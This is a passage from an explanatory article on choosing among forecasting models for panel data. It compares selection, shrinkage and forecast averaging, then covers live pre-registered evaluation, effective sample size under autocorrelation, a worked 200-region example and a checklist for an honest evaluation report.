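Keeping the simpler model does worse than selection when candidates are usually as good as the reference and switching is free, because it passes up small gains, but it is much safer when the reference is hard to beat. Shrinkage has the best results in both columns, but the calculation gives it the correct average and spread of true leads. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the average candidate equals the reference would adopt nearly every winner in the last column and lose about as much as someone who always picks the top scorer. Shrinkage also does worse than selection when one candidate is exceptional. A model with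 a true lead of 8 points would have an average shrunken lead of only 1.3, below the 2 points needed to justify a switch.

Averaging the candidates' forecasts avoids the need to choose one. In a 2022 review of more than 50 years of the field, *forecast combinations* can include forecasts from models, experts and other averages. Suppose each of the 20 candidates has an average squared error of 100 and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.95. The average of their forecasts then has a squared error of 95.25. This is a gain of 4.75 points, compared with 0.75 from selection above, and it requires no scores.

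Averaging forecasts is less accurate than using the best model alone when that model is much better than the others and the analyst can identify it. Take two unbiased models with mean squared errors of 100 and 150. An equal average beats the better model only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.61. If the correlation is 0.9, the average has a mean squared error of 118. Forecasts for the same panel tend to have highly correlated errors because they miss the same shocks, so the analyst should remove clearly inferior models before averaging.

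Fitting the weights can also cause overfitting. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", in which weights estimated from past data often do worse than equal ones. The COVID-19 forecasters' preference for a simple median is another example. But *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) did not find the puzzle in five databases of intensive-care measurements. Compared with the best single model, fitted weights for each variable reduced the error by 8.7 percent on average, and the best fixed weighting rule by 7.9 percent. Choosing one model for each variable reduced it by only 3.8 percent, which the paper attributes to overfitting. In this study, averaging models instead of choosing one made more difference than how the weights were set.

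Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2022), in *Forecasting With Panel Data*, tested combinations of pooled and unit-by-unit forecasts on real panels. For prices in 202 categories of consumer spending, combinations beat the unit-by-unit forecasts for up to 96 percent of the series and were the worst method for at most 0.5 percent. For house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, combinations beat the unit-by-unit forecasts in more than 90 percent of areas, but methods that shrink each area's coefficients towards the panel average did better than combinations. Pesaran and colleagues expect little gain from combining when units are nearly identical or extremely different, because one of the two forecasts is then clearly better.

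Selecting a single model can also be competitive when there is a lot of data on how each model performs. *Model combinations through revised base-rates* (2021) compared many schemes on 95,434 series and found that choosing one model for each series worked reasonably well, although a weighted average was best for yearly data. The safest approach for a panel is to add the equal average to the candidates before scoring begins and use the nested evaluation to compare it with the rule that selects a single model.

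### Recording forecasts before the outcome

*TS-Arena* evaluates models live using a protocol called forecast pre-registration. In each round, the platform supplies the latest 1,000 values of each series. Participants must submit their forecasts before the next value appears, which leaves them 14 minutes for quarter-hourly data and 59 minutes for hourly data. The platform rejects late submissions and scores the rest once the outcomes are known. It also keeps the original version of data that the providers later correct, so researchers can check which data a model could have used.

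The replay of 2025 covers 186 energy series, over 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million forecast values, but it contains far fewer independent periods than rounds. The platform runs 14 challenges a day, or 5,110 a year, so the rounds cover at most 365 separate days. The price, demand and generation series appear in both a quarter-hourly and an hourly challenge, and a windy day in Germany affects many of them at once. The hourly forecasts run three days ahead, so those made on consecutive days overlap.

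If the daily loss differentials between two models had an autocorrelation of 0.5, the 365 days would be equivalent to about 122 independent days. At 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 41. Newer models have much shorter records. Chronos-2 joined after its release on 17 October, and its 228 quarter-hourly rounds on the German series cover 76 days at three rounds a day. Those days are equivalent to about 26 independent days at an autocorrelation of 0.5 and nine at 0.8, and none of them falls in spring or summer. Because even the full year contains each season only once, an analyst cannot use it to tell whether a model is good in winter generally or was good only in the winter months of 2025.

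Live evaluation can take years. Suppose an analyst picks one candidate for the 200 regions today, and its true lead is 3 points. If the autocorrelation between quarters is 0.5, the analyst would need about 33 new quarters, or more than eight years, for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. If quarters are independent, it would take about three years. Daily forecasts provide evidence much faster, but a month of them still measures performance only in that month, as the contested results from the *LiveHouse-TS* benchmark showed.

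While it waits for evidence, an organisation can adopt the candidate with the highest expected lead and keep recording forecasts from the reference, the rejected candidates and their average. For 20 candidates and 200 regions, that is 4,000 numbers a quarter. The models have to stay fixed, or at least follow a fixed rule for refitting, because redesigning a model means starting its record again.

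### The 200-region panel from start to finish

Suppose the panel has 48 quarters of history and the models need 16 of them for the first fit, which leaves 32 to score. The analyst holds out the last four and works with the other 28, which contain about as much information as ten independent quarters if the autocorrelation is 0.5. The organisation reviews its model once a year, so the analyst applies the selection rule after 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 scored quarters and records performance over the four quarters that follow each selection.

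The table shows what the analyst should expect, in points of lead over the reference. The figures assume 20 candidates with independent errors.

| Quantity | All 20 candidates equal to the reference | True leads vary by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score on the 28 quarters that chose it | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Nested average over 20 recorded quarters | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Chosen model's lead in the year after the choice | 0.4 | 1.4 |
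| Chosen model's lead in later years | 0 | 1.1 |

The nested average is close to the next year's result in both columns, while the winner's score is at least twice as high. But the nested average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the analyst could not reliably tell the two columns apart. After recording the nested result and making the final choice, the analyst opens the four sealed quarters. A result 6 or more points below the nested average would be a reason to look for an error. A smaller difference would mean little, because that year's result has a standard error of 3.0 points.

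An honest report on this exercise would state:

- how many candidates the analyst scored, including abandoned versions, and when the list and the selection rule became final
- the loss function, the forecast horizon, and which version of the data each forecast used
- that the panel has 28 development quarters, worth about ten independent ones, and the autocorrelation behind that estimate
- the winner's score on those quarters, labelled as the score that chose it
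- the nested average with its standard error, and how often the choice changed between reviews
- the result for the sealed year, whatever it was, and the fact that the analyst opened it once
- the scores of the reference model and the equal average of all candidates over the same quarters
- the average loss differential in each quarter, so that readers can see whether one quarter produced the lead
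- the smallest lead the evaluation could reliably detect, which is about 3.5 points here
- where the organisation stores its forecasts for coming quarters, and the date on which it will compare the models again
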